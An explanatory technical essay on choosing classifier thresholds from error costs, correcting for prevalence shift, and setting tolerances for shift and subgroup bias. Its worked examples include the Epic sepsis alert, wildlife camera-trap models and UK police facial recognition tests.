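Anyone who knows a decision-maker's threshold can calculate the cost ratio it implies. Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2024), in *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation*, illustrate this with a doctor who treats only patients above a risk *z*. At exactly *z*, the doctor must be indifferent between treating and not treating. Treating everyone in a group with that average risk helps a share *z* and needlessly treats a share 1 − *z*, so the total benefit to the first must equal the total harm to the second. The benefit of treating one person who needs it is therefore (1 − *z*)/*z* times the harm of treating one who does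 not. Doctors who prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol, at a 10% risk of cardiovascular disease thus consider the benefit of treating one person who would have had an event equal to the harm of treating nine who would not. A threshold of 7.5%, also in use, raises the nine to about twelve.

Few doctors think in cost ratios, but many can say how many procedures they would accept to find one case of disease. Vickers and colleagues imagine a doctor who says "I wouldn't do more than 10 biopsies to find one high-grade cancer". That doctor accepts at most nine unnecessary biopsies for each such cancer found, which corresponds to a threshold of 10%.

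The ratio also depends on how well the action works. Suppose a drug prevents 10% of heart attacks and causes an equally harmful side effect in 1% of the people who take it. Treatment breaks even when a patient's risk of heart attack is 10%, because the drug lowers that risk by one percentage point, which equals the risk of the side effect. If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would fall to 5%, with no change in the disease or the model.

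Inferring error costs from a threshold works only if the score is a calibrated probability. The sepsis model's thresholds of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory were the points that gave the same sensitivity, so the difference between them reflects how the scores behaved at each site. Reading them as percentages would wrongly imply that a miss is about six times as bad as a false alarm in Michigan and less than twice as bad at Emory.

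### When the prevalence changes

Prevalence does not appear in the threshold rule, but it affects the probability that the user compares with the threshold. A system built where 10% of cases are positive will overstate the probability where only 2% are. The Bayes' rule correction is easiest in odds, which are a probability divided by its complement:

> new odds = old odds × (odds of the new prevalence / odds of the old prevalence)

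Suppose the system gives a case a score of 0.30, which is equivalent to odds of 0.30/0.70, or 0.429. If prevalence falls from 0.10 to 0.02, the prevalence odds fall from 0.10/0.90, or 0.111, to 0.02/0.98, or 0.0204. Multiplying the case's odds by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old gives 0.429 × 0.0204/0.111, or 0.079, which is a probability of about 0.073.

In a use where a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 0.10. The uncorrected score of 0.30 is above that threshold and the corrected probability of 0.073 is below it, so the shift changes the right decision in this case from acting to not acting. In a use where the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 0.5. Both values are below it, so the right decision is not to act, with or without the correction.

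The correction also reverses some decisions in the equal-cost use. With a threshold of 0.5, it reverses the decision for every score between 0.5 and about 0.84, and with a threshold of 0.10, for every score between 0.10 and about 0.38. The harm in each use depends on how many cases fall in its range and how costly the wrong decisions are. If the target is rare and most scores are low, the lower range will usually contain more cases. A team can correct either use by converting the scores or, equivalently, by raising the threshold on the old scores to the top of the range.

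The correction assumes a prior probability shift, in which only prevalence changes. This assumption is plausible when a disease produces its symptoms in the same way wherever it occurs. The assumption fails if a clinic has a lower prevalence because it also sees patients at an earlier stage, since its sick patients then have milder symptoms than those in the training data.

It also fits diagnosis better than forecasting. Flores and colleagues explain that today's air pressure helps cause tomorrow's rain, while a disease causes the symptoms a doctor sees now. If rain becomes rarer because pressure patterns have changed, there is no reason to expect rainy days to follow the same mix of patterns as before. A model that predicts a heart attack within ten years may be closer to a weather forecast than to a diagnosis.

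Even when the assumption holds, the correction needs both accurate original odds and an accurate new prevalence. If the original odds were double what they should be, the corrected odds will be too. The case with a score of 0.30 falls below the threshold of 0.10 only if the new prevalence is under about 2.8%. At 3%, its corrected probability is 0.107, and the user should still act. A hospital that knows only that the prevalence is "a few per cent" cannot tell whether to act on this case.

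### What accuracy and the ROC curve leave out

Accuracy is 1 minus the expected cost when a false positive and a false negative each cost 1. Choosing a system by its accuracy therefore assumes that the two errors cost the same, even if no one has considered what they cost. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, observe that a court choosing a system this way would treat wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad.

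The ROC curve plots a system's sensitivity against its false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it, or AUC, equals the c-statistic and depends only on the order of the scores. Vickers and colleagues illustrate this limitation by dividing every prediction of a hypothetical cancer model by ten. The AUC stays the same, but a man with a 40% risk is now told that his risk is 4% and may decline a biopsy. The AUC also stays the same when prevalence falls from 10% to 2%, if the scores of people with and without the disease are distributed as before, even though some decisions should change.

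A developer cannot avoid choosing costs by reporting the AUC. David Hand showed in 2009 that, for a calibrated model, the AUC is equivalent to an average of expected cost over many cost ratios, weighted according to the model's distribution of scores. Two models with different score distributions are therefore evaluated with different weights, which nobody chose. The AUC makes more sense when capacity is limited and users need a ranking, as with the intensive care beds.

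Accuracy and AUC are nevertheless standard measures. Flores, Schiff and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2024. Among papers that evaluated binary classifiers, more than half of those at ICML and at FAccT reported accuracy. At CHIL, a health conference, AUC was the most common measure. The exact shares depend on how well the language model reviewed the papers.

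*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* proposes an alternative for when the cost ratio is known but the prevalence is not. The evaluator first chooses the lowest and highest plausible prevalence, for example by asking clinicians. For each prevalence in that range, the method corrects the scores, applies the threshold that the costs require and calculates the net benefit. It then averages the results, weighting prevalences evenly on a log-odds scale. If the range runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, about half the weight falls on each side of 1 in 1,000. On an ordinary scale, almost all the weight would fall on prevalences above 1 in 1,000.

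A single formula gives the average across prevalences, so there is no need to repeat the calculation for each one. The formula clips the scores, replacing any that fall outside a certain band with the nearest end of the band. The earlier example shows why this is legitimate. If the threshold is 0.10 and the prevalence could be anywhere from 2% to 10%, a case with an original score below 0.10 never justifies action, and one above 0.38 always does. The precise value matters only for scores in between, because only those can lead to different decisions as the prevalence changes.

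Flores and colleagues tried this kind of analysis on public intensive care records, using an existing score that predicts death in hospital. The AUC was higher for African American patients than for white patients, but the predicted probabilities were badly calibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for white patients. Someone who looked only at the AUC would have concluded that the score served African American patients better. Flores and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to show that the pattern holds in the full database.

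The method relies on the same assumption as the prevalence correction, so it measures robustness to only one kind of shift. Its results can vary widely from sample to sample when the costs are very unequal. If the cost ratio is also uncertain, averaging over both produces formulas that are hard to compute and harder to interpret.

### Referring a case to a person

A system can also leave the decision to a person. In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when this is worthwhile if all errors cost the same. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) gives the rule for any costs. The system finds the decision with the lowest expected cost, and refers the case if referral would cost less.

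Suppose a miss costs 9, a false alarm costs 1 and a referral costs 0.3, and let *p* be the probability that a case is positive. Dismissing the case has an expected cost of 9*p*, which exceeds the referral cost when *p* is above about 3.3%. Acting on it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, which exceeds the referral cost when *p* is below 70%. The system should therefore refer every case between about 3.3% and 70%. It can act with up to a 30% chance of being wrong, but it can dismiss a case only if the chance of a miss is no more than about 3.3%. If both errors cost 1, the same referral cost gives a range from 30% to 70%.

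Referral can protect some cases from an uncorrected shift, but not all. The case whose probability fell from 0.30 to 0.073 goes to a person whether or not the system corrects for the shift. But after the fall in prevalence to 2%, a score of 0.70 corresponds to a true probability of only 0.30, and an uncorrected system would act on that score without referring the case to a person.

The calculation assumes that a referral always produces a correct answer at a fixed cost, but reviewers make mistakes. If the reviewer misses one in ten real cases, and each miss still costs 9, the expected cost of a referral rises to 0.3 + 0.9*p*. The range worth referring then shrinks to between about 3.7% and 37%, because above 37% acting at once has a lower expected cost. Referral would be a poor choice for most cases if the reviewer were as inattentive as the operator in the Tempe crash.

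Some organisations cannot express the cost of a referral in the same unit as the cost of an error. Franc and colleagues describe two alternatives. The first sets a maximum average cost for the cases the system decides itself, and refers as few cases as possible within that limit. The second fixes the share of cases the system must decide, and minimises their average cost. A clinic whose staff can review one case in five could use the second. Franc and colleagues prove that both lead to the same kind of policy as Chow's rule, in which people receive the cases with the highest expected cost.

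### Working with a range of cost ratios

Hardly anyone can say exactly how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes this ratio as typically subjective and varying between clinicians and patients. That is a good reason to avoid a very precise threshold, but not to leave costs out, because every threshold implies a ratio, including the default of 0.5. Vickers and colleagues add that a model that predicts a 40% risk cannot help anyone decide if nobody can say whether that risk is high or low.

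A rough range for the cost ratio, meaning how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, is often enough to decide whether to use an alert. Compared with having no alert, the sepsis alert avoids 25 misses but raises 163 false alarms, so it is better if a miss is more than about 6.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Compared with checking every patient, it adds 16 misses but avoids 796 false alarms, so it is better if a miss is less than about 50 times as bad. Staff who disagree about whether the ratio is 10 or 40 can still agree to use the alert, although they may want different thresholds.

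A range of cost ratios also shows which individual decisions are in doubt. For syphilis, *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* takes a missed case to be 10 to 100 times as costly as unnecessary treatment, so the threshold for treatment lies between about 1% and 9%. Everyone who accepts that range should treat a patient with a 15% probability of syphilis and leave one with a 0.5% probability untreated. The exact ratio matters only for patients whose probability falls between the two thresholds, and a doctor can discuss with them whether to treat.

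Vickers and colleagues recommend agreeing on the range of thresholds before looking at a model's results. For prostate biopsies, they consider it unreasonable to demand a risk above 20% before doing one. If the model has the highest net benefit throughout the range, doctors can use it without settling on one ratio. If the best policy changes within the range, the model's value is unproven, or limited to people with certain preferences. In their hypothetical study, the test is better than doing a biopsy on every man only at thresholds above about 7%, so it would be a poor choice for a man who would want a biopsy at a 5% risk. They warn researchers against finding the thresholds where a model does well and then recommending those thresholds to patients.

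When two models each perform better in part of the range, an average over the whole range can help to choose between them. Flores, Schiff and colleagues tested this on models that predict breast cancer. Doctors can use these models to decide whether to offer the preventive drug tamoxifen. Experts have suggested risk thresholds of 1.66%, 2% and 3%, which imply that a missed case is about 32 to 59 times as bad as unnecessary treatment. The researchers compared a standard model with one they had tuned to a 2% threshold.

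The researchers first compared the models using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. This is equivalent to averaging the expected cost over every possible cost ratio, including ratios that no doctor would accept. The tuned model scored 0.0415, much worse than the standard model's 0.0263 (lower is better). But when the researchers averaged only over thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, the tuned model's expected cost was about 18% lower than the standard model's. The tuned model stayed ahead when they moved the ends of the range moderately, but widening the range towards all possible ratios eventually put the standard model ahead again.

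## How much shift a use can tolerate

A threshold chosen to suit the error costs keeps expected cost low as long as the data stay the same. After a shift, both error rates can rise at that threshold, and the error costs determine how much they can rise before someone has to act.

### From a risk budget to a permitted error rate

Suppose a shift raises the false negative rate by ΔFNR and the false positive rate by ΔFPR, while prevalence stays at π. Subtracting the old expected cost from the new one gives

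> extra cost per decision = π × C_FN × ΔFNR + (1 − π) × C_FP × ΔFPR

Multiplying this by the number of decisions gives the extra harm over a period. Those responsible can compare it with a risk budget, the total expected harm they have decided to accept from the use over that period. The system's existing errors take up part of the budget, so a shift can add only what remains. With N decisions and B units remaining, the tolerance is B/N units per decision. If only the false negative rate changes, the largest acceptable rise is

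> largest ΔFNR = B / (N × π × C_FN)

In a hypothetical example, two organisations use the same classifier for different purposes. Each makes a million decisions a year at a prevalence of 1%, which gives 10,000 positive cases, and each has 10,000 cost units left in its budget. A miss costs 1 unit in one use and 100,000 in the other. The table adds a third use between these extremes.

| Cost of a miss | Extra misses the budget allows per year | Largest rise in the miss rate |
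|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 10,000, which is every positive case | No limit |
| 100 units | 100 | 1 percentage point |
| 100,000 units | 0.1 | 0.001 percentage points |

The tolerance is 0.01 cost units per decision in every row, but the rise in the miss rate that it permits varies greatly with the cost of a miss. If a miss costs 1 unit, the classifier could miss every case and stay within the tolerance. If a miss costs 100,000 units, the organisation can accept only one extra miss in ten years.

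A use that tolerates any number of misses may still be sensitive to false alarms. Each organisation also has 990,000 negative cases a year, so if a false alarm costs 1 unit, a rise of about one percentage point in the false positive rate uses up the budget of 10,000 units. If the miss rate rises too, the cost of the extra misses counts against the same budget.

The permitted rise also depends on how long the shift lasts. In the middle row, the miss rate can be one point higher for a year, or 12 points higher for a month if someone then corrects it. If the number of decisions doubles, the permitted rise halves, unless those responsible also decide to accept twice as much harm.

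In the bottom row, a single miss costs ten times the annual budget, so nobody could watch the miss rate approach its limit. The organisation would do better to make each miss less harmful. A cheap human check that caught 90% of misses in time would make the permitted rise about ten times as large.

A change in prevalence can raise the expected cost of errors above what a use can tolerate, even if the error rates stay the same. If prevalence rises by Δπ, expected cost per decision changes by Δπ × (FNR × C_FN − FPR × C_FP). For example, if an epidemic doubles the number of sick patients, a system that misses the same share of them will miss twice as many.

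The monitoring method of Podkopaev and Ramdas needs a tolerance, and B/N can serve as that tolerance if the monitored loss is the cost of each error. One of their examples is a warning when accuracy has fallen by 10%. In the uses above, a fall of ten percentage points would mean 100,000 more errors a year. Even at 1 unit per error, that is ten times the remaining budget. Their method also requires an upper limit on the loss from a single case, because without one (or some further assumption) no sample can show how far the observed average loss is from the true average. A team that monitors costs therefore has to estimate the cost of the worst error it counts.

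### Wildlife cameras at new sites

Ecologists often use classifiers to name the species in photos from camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically. A fixed camera photographs the same background repeatedly, so a classifier can learn the background along with the animals. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) notes that accuracy routinely drops when a model first runs in a new setting.

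*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for real-world dataset shift, includes a test of this problem. In the version that *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes, developers train a model on 129,809 images from 243 cameras, then test it on 8,154 other images from the same cameras and 42,791 images from 48 new ones. The score is macro F1, which combines false positives and false negatives for each species and averages over species, so rare animals count as much as common ones. A standard model scored 47.0 out of 100 on familiar cameras and 31.0 on new ones. Unfamiliar backgrounds may not explain the whole drop, because the mix of species also differs from camera to camera and affects the score.

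Newer models can do much better at new sites, but their accuracy varies widely. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) compared four models on 31,131 images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, none of which came from the data used to build the best model, DeepFaune-SSA. That model first locates each animal and then classifies a cropped picture of it. It named the species correctly in 90.1% of images. Two detectors trained on the same regional data, which locate and classify animals in a single step, were correct in 55.6% and 54.7%. SpeciesNet, a global model trained on more than 65 million images, was correct in 53.0%.

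Even the best model, DeepFaune-SSA, scored higher in development, when it was tested on new cameras from familiar projects, than in places that had contributed no data. Its classifier had a macro F1 of 0.991 on held-out crops from those cameras, compared with 0.902 for the full system on the three new datasets. Part of this difference arises because the full system also has to find the animal.

Fergus counted an answer as wrong if it was too general to trigger an alert for a particular species. SpeciesNet gave a correct but broader label, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo, in 31.7% of images. A ranger who needs alerts about one species would receive none for these images, but an ecologist sorting an archive could start from the broader label. If these answers count as acceptable, SpeciesNet's success rate rises to about 85%.

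An archive can tolerate a large loss of accuracy when people review the labels. A fall from 90% to 55% adds 3,500 wrong labels per 10,000 images. If reviewers already look at every image and take five extra seconds to correct each mistake, the shift adds about five hours of work. Such review is common. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) cites an evaluation of camera-trap platforms which concluded that most users would still need to review the predictions.

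Ecologists can also average over many images, so one wrong label has little effect on an estimate. But averaging removes only errors unrelated to the comparison they want to make. If a model misses more animals in woodland than in desert, woodland will appear to have fewer animals however many images they collect.

The tolerance is smaller when a classification triggers an immediate response. Fergus describes a project in Kenya where an elephant alert opens a valve on the water supply to a well shared with the local community. The project uses one of the single-step detectors, which found no animal in about a quarter of the test images. That miss rate would be a nuisance in an archive that people review, but at the well a missed elephant produces no alert for anyone to review. Fergus suggests the site could switch to the two-step model.

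### The Epic sepsis alert

Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the first version of Epic's sepsis model by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested it on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 at the University of Michigan. The alert flagged 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 that involved sepsis. It identified only 183 sepsis cases that doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time.

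The model's c-statistic was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The gap reflects more than dataset shift. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians intervened. The model could therefore score well by recognising patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. The Michigan team used a different definition and excluded scores calculated after doctors had intervened. Bias in the original labels may have caused much of the problem, and it would have misled hospitals even if their patients had closely resembled Epic's.

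Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses. A higher threshold would also miss more than the 67% of cases the alert already missed, so it would help only where staff could catch those cases another way.

The pandemic then caused a clearer shift. Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that alerts rose significantly across four health systems even though the hospitals had fewer patients. Michigan switched off its alert in response to the same kind of change.

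Epic released a second version in 2022, using a different type of model that hospitals can tune to their own past patients. The 2026 evaluation by Wong and colleagues compared both versions at four health systems. The second version was better at every site, with c-statistics between 0.82 and 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. At 60% sensitivity, only 7% to 14% of the first version's alerts were correct. Epic told the researchers in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

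The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count, because the new model's early scores are unreliable until one is available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If they count as misses, the alert catches about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Some of the difference between the hospitals therefore comes from how quickly they draw and process blood.

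Two other teams tested the second version in silent mode. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the general model, without local tuning, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained the model on their own health system's records and tested it on 198,494 later hospital visits (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). The table gives results per hospital stay or visit.

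| Evaluation | Version | c-statistic | Sepsis cases caught | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, 2021 | First | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | Second, tuned locally | 0.82–0.92 | 60%, fixed by design | 13–26% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Second, not tuned | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Second, trained locally | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |

The rows use different thresholds, and the 2021 evaluation also used a different definition of sepsis. The definition alone can change the results considerably. When Dutta's team applied three established definitions to the same visits, the c-statistic ranged from 0.85 to 0.94.

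The results also depend on whether researchers judge each stay or each prediction. The model updates its score every 15 minutes, but clinicians must respond to an alert when it appears, without knowing how the stay will end. Tuttle's team therefore took the highest score from each two-hour window and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. Judged this way, the average c-statistic fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alerts per true one rose from 6 to 24. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the c-statistic to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm could suppress a later true one. Dutta's team reported a c-statistic of 0.84 for predictions over eight hours, but their model was trained locally and they summarised the predictions differently.

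Under the tolerance formula, the harm from a further shift depends on how much worse a missed sepsis case is than a false alarm. Suppose a shift raises the alert's miss rate by ten percentage points. At Michigan's prevalence of 4.1%, that adds 4.1 misses per 1,000 visits. If a miss is as bad as 40 false alarms, the added misses do as much harm as 164 false alarms, about as many as the alert already raises per 1,000 visits. If a miss is only ten times as bad as a false alarm, they do as much harm as 41.

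The formula assumes that each false alarm does the same harm, however many there are. Tuttle and colleagues warn that 24 false alerts for every true one could lead clinicians to stop paying attention. If they do, more false alarms also leave more patients with untreated sepsis, and the tolerance is smaller than the formula gives.

Some hospitals may still benefit from an alert that is usually wrong. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) studied one health system before and after clinicians could see Epic's scores. In the four months afterwards, 1.21% of patients died in hospital, compared with an expected 1.82% without the alert. The expected figure came from models built on earlier patients, so other changes in patients or care could explain part of the difference. Antibiotic use also fell, although an alert that prompts treatment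 might be expected to increase it.

Hospitals should not rely on older summaries to decide whether to adopt Epic's current sepsis model. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that a meta-analysis of studies published up to August 2025 found an average c-statistic of 0.65 for Epic's sepsis model. Epic objected that most of the studies tested its first-generation models, and the newer evaluations support this objection.

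### When the average hides one condition

Dutta and colleagues' overall c-statistic of 0.89 includes many visits where sepsis was easy to rule out. In two-thirds of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and only 0.3% of those visits involved sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, 10% of whom had sepsis, the c-statistic was 0.75. For predictions over eight hours, the c-statistic was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

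Models that identify species in wildlife camera images show the same pattern. SpeciesNet was correct on 53.0% of images across the three African datasets, but on only 34.2% of the images from Malawian woodland. DeepFaune-SSA performed similarly in all three habitats, but its most common misidentifications often occurred in infrared images taken at night. *SatoyamaCT* (2026), a benchmark of night-time infrared images from Japanese farmland, separates the effects of region, camera placement and lighting, so developers can see which change causes a model to fail.

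An average error rate weights each condition by how often it occurs. Suppose a car's obstacle detector misses 0.1% of obstacles in all weather, and its makers will tolerate a rise to 0.2%. If snow accounts for 1% of encounters with obstacles, the miss rate in snow could rise to 10% and the average would still be only 0.199%. The detector would be within tolerance overall, but passengers and pedestrians would face a hundred times the usual miss rate whenever it snowed. If the car then moved to a place where snow accounted for 20% of encounters, the average would rise to about 2.1% with no further change in the detector.

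A worst-case criterion is meant to prevent this. If R₁, R₂ and so on are the expected costs in each condition, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares of decisions made in them, the two approaches are

> average: minimise w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …
>
> worst case: minimise the largest of R₁, R₂, …

Researchers call the second approach distributionally robust optimisation. Its advantage is that a limit on the expected cost in the worst listed condition holds however often it snows, because no mixture of the listed conditions can have a higher expected cost than the worst one.

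This protection can make the system worse in ordinary conditions. Suppose developers can choose between two obstacle detectors with these miss rates:

| | Clear weather | Snow | Average with 1% snow | Average with 20% snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.1% | 10% | 0.20% | 2.08% |
| Detector B | 0.3% | 3% | 0.33% | 0.84% |

B is better by the worst-case criterion. But where snow accounts for 1% of encounters, B misses 128 more obstacles per 100,000 than A, and those extra misses can kill people too. B misses fewer obstacles overall only when snow accounts for more than about 2.8% of encounters. The makers could also use A and keep the car off the road in snow, if they can reliably detect snow and passengers can wait.

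Worst-case training also needs a list of conditions and enough labelled examples of each. If one condition contains blurred images that no model could classify, it may dominate training without the model getting any better at it. The guarantee covers only the listed conditions. The WILDS paper tested a common version called Group DRO, with each camera as a separate condition, but it did no better at new cameras than ordinary training. Both methods used the same settings, so more tuning might have helped. A plausible explanation is that images from a new camera are not just a mixture of images from old ones.

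Adapting a model to each site is another option, but it can lower accuracy at some sites. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) describes models tuned separately for individual cameras. Tuning generally improved accuracy but reduced it at 72 cameras. At six of them, accuracy fell by more than 10%, in each case because the tuning images differed severely from the test images. A team that checked only the average improvement would have made the system worse at those sites.

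For most uses, a separate tolerance for each important condition is easier to apply than a full worst-case criterion. The car's makers could require a miss rate below 0.2% overall and below 1% in snow. Both detectors in the example would fail the snow requirement, and A's good average could not make up for that failure.

### What theoretical bounds can promise

Ideally, developers could calculate the damage from a shift before using the system in a new place. Theoretical bounds promise something close to this, a maximum for the new error rate based on the old one and a measure of how far the data have changed. A simple bound uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event:

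> new error rate ≤ old error rate + total variation distance

This is true for any classifier and any kind of shift, provided that the distance is measured over both inputs and categories. But the maximum has to cover the case where every change in the data produces an error, so it is usually far too high.

The bound can be far larger than the actual rise in error, as an example from Podkopaev and Ramdas shows. They simulate two categories whose inputs form well-separated clusters. One category then falls from 70% of cases to 30%, while the clusters stay the same. The total variation distance is 0.4, so the bound allows the error rate to rise by 40 percentage points. For the best possible classifier on the old data, the error rate actually rises from about 2.1% to 3.0%. A team that can tolerate a rise of one percentage point could accept this shift, but could not establish this from the bound.

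The problem is worse for images. If a program can tell old images from new ones with 95% accuracy, given equal numbers of each, the distance is at least 0.9. The "Name That Dataset" experiments suggest that neural networks can often do this, so the bound would allow almost any error rate. Tighter bounds count only differences that the chosen type of model could detect, but they also include a term for how well the best single model could perform on both datasets, which nobody can estimate without labelled data from the new place.

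Importance weighting can give an estimate instead of a maximum. It recalculates the old test results, giving more weight to the kinds of input that are more common in the new data. Under covariate shift, this gives the right answer on average without any new labels, as long as the old data include every kind of input that occurs in the new place. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that the guarantees typically become vacuous when some kinds are missing from the old data.

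Inputs that are very rare in the old test set cause nearly as much trouble as missing ones. Suppose snow appears in one of 10,000 old test images but in 20% of the new ones. That one image would need a weight of 2,000, and whether the detector got it right would change the estimated error rate by 20 percentage points. Testing the detector on a modest number of labelled snow images would be far more informative.

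Bounds on error under dataset shift can help developers understand which assumptions a method relies on. But a hospital or carmaker can seldom use them to determine whether a particular shift exceeds its tolerance, because the permitted rise in error is often a few percentage points or less and the bounds are much looser than that.

### Does a risk budget make harm negotiable?

If a death counts as 100,000 units and the annual budget is 10,000, the organisation is planning for an average of one death every ten years. Many people would object to writing that down. A budget can make a preventable death look like an ordinary expense, and a company with units to spare might see no reason to fix a known fault. The people who set the budget may also be safe from the harm it permits.

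The usual reply is that anyone who uses an imperfect system already accepts some expected harm, whether or not they state how much. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking reduced false alarms but increased the risk from real obstacles. A written limit on that risk would have given safety staff or regulators something to check and dispute. Refusing to accept any harm would rule out almost every use, including some that prevent more harm than they cause. If a hospital switches off a sepsis alert, some patients the alert would have caught may be treated too late.

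This reply rebuts the claim that a budget creates the trade-off, but it does not show that the organisation has the right to make the trade on other people's behalf. A pedestrian gains nothing from the passengers' smoother ride and never agreed to bear the extra risk. Adding the passengers' benefits and the pedestrian's losses in the same unit hides this conflict.

Three changes to the budget would meet part of the objection. Those responsible can treat it as a ceiling and still fix any fault that is cheap to fix. They can give the people at risk a say in setting it. They can also keep separate budgets for deaths, injuries and inconvenience, so that no amount of time saved can offset a death. Each budget then gives a largest acceptable rise in the error rate, and the smallest of these is the tolerance for the use.

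## How much bias a use can tolerate

A risk budget limits the total harm from a use, but nearly all of that harm could still fall on one group of people. Dataset bias can cause this, because a system that learned from few examples of a group often makes more errors on its members. Those responsible have to estimate the harm to each group separately to decide whether a use can tolerate the bias.

### From a subgroup gap to unequal harm

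A subgroup gap is the difference in an error rate between two groups. If an error costs members of both groups the same, and the system makes equally many decisions about each of them, then

> extra harm per person = gap × error cost × decisions per person

Suppose a face-matching system has a false positive rate of 5.5% for group A and 0.5% for group B, and a photo app uses it to sort pictures of each person into an album. If each family sorts 1,000 faces a year and takes two seconds to remove each wrong picture, a family in group A spends 110 seconds a year removing them and a family in group B spends 10. Few people would notice the difference, unless the errors were insulting, as when Google Photos labeled Black people "gorillas".

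Now suppose police use the same system to look for suspects among photographs of people they have arrested before. Each year they run 10,000 searches per group for people who are not in the database. The system returns a wrong person in 550 searches for group A and 50 for group B, and the wrong person usually belongs to the same group as the person sought. If officers fail to dismiss one wrong match in 50, 11 people from group A and one from group B are wrongly suspected. The gap between the groups is the same as in the photo app, but here a wrong match can lead to someone being jailed.

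Groups seldom face equal numbers of decisions. If police run three times as many searches for group A as for group B, the false matches in group A rise to 1,650, which is 33 times group B's number, although the error rate is only 11 times as high. Cutting group A's error rate to 0.5% would reduce its false matches to 150, still three times group B's number. Each error can also do more harm in one group, for example if its members are more likely to lose their jobs after an arrest.

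### The test of the Police National Database

The Police National Database lets UK forces share records, including about 19 million photographs of people in custody. Officers who have a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera or doorbell, can search these photographs for similar faces. Police call this retrospective facial recognition. Forces run around 25,000 such searches a month with an algorithm from Cognitec, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test it commissioned.

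The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the full results. The laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, took photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the Police Cadets and searched for their faces in a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs. The database had roughly equal numbers of men and women, and of Asian, Black and white people. In 3,513 searches, it also held a custody-style picture of the volunteer, so there was a true match to find. In the other 3,914, it did not, so any match was false.

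With no threshold, the system ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches, but without one it also returns candidates when the right person is absent. The threshold therefore determines how often a search brings up only innocent people. The table gives, for each threshold, the share of true matches found and the share of searches for an absent person that returned at least one candidate.

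| Threshold | True matches found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At 0.80, the false positive rate was about 10% for Black women, compared with 0.1% for white women and 0.4% for Black men. An audit that looked at ethnicity and sex separately would therefore have understated the problem. The test included just 60 Black women, and the laboratory gives a standard error of 2.6 percentage points for their rate. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%, which is still far above the rate for white women.

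As the threshold falls, the bias shrinks as a ratio but grows in percentage points. At 0.80, the error rate for Black subjects was more than 100 times the rate for white subjects, a gap of 5.5 percentage points. At 0.70, it was about four times as high, but the gap was 39 points. The gap in percentage points is the better guide because harm depends on how many extra people the system wrongly returns.

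The strictest threshold, 0.90, produced no false positives in the test, though this does not prove that the true rate is zero. At that threshold, the system missed 2.1% of true matches for Asian subjects, 8.7% for white subjects and 13.1% for Black subjects. Raising the threshold therefore removed the inequality in false positives but exposed one in misses. A false positive harms an innocent person in the database, while a miss may harm the unidentified offender's next victim.

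The laboratory also examined how each group's share of false matches depends on whom police search for. At a threshold of 0.70, with equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false candidates and white men 4%. When the laboratory weighted the searches to match police arrests, the shares were 9% and 29%. It concluded that the choice of faces to search for can affect these shares more than the algorithm does. But Black women accounted for about 1% of these arrests and white men for 69%, so the algorithm still heavily over-represented Black women among the false candidates.

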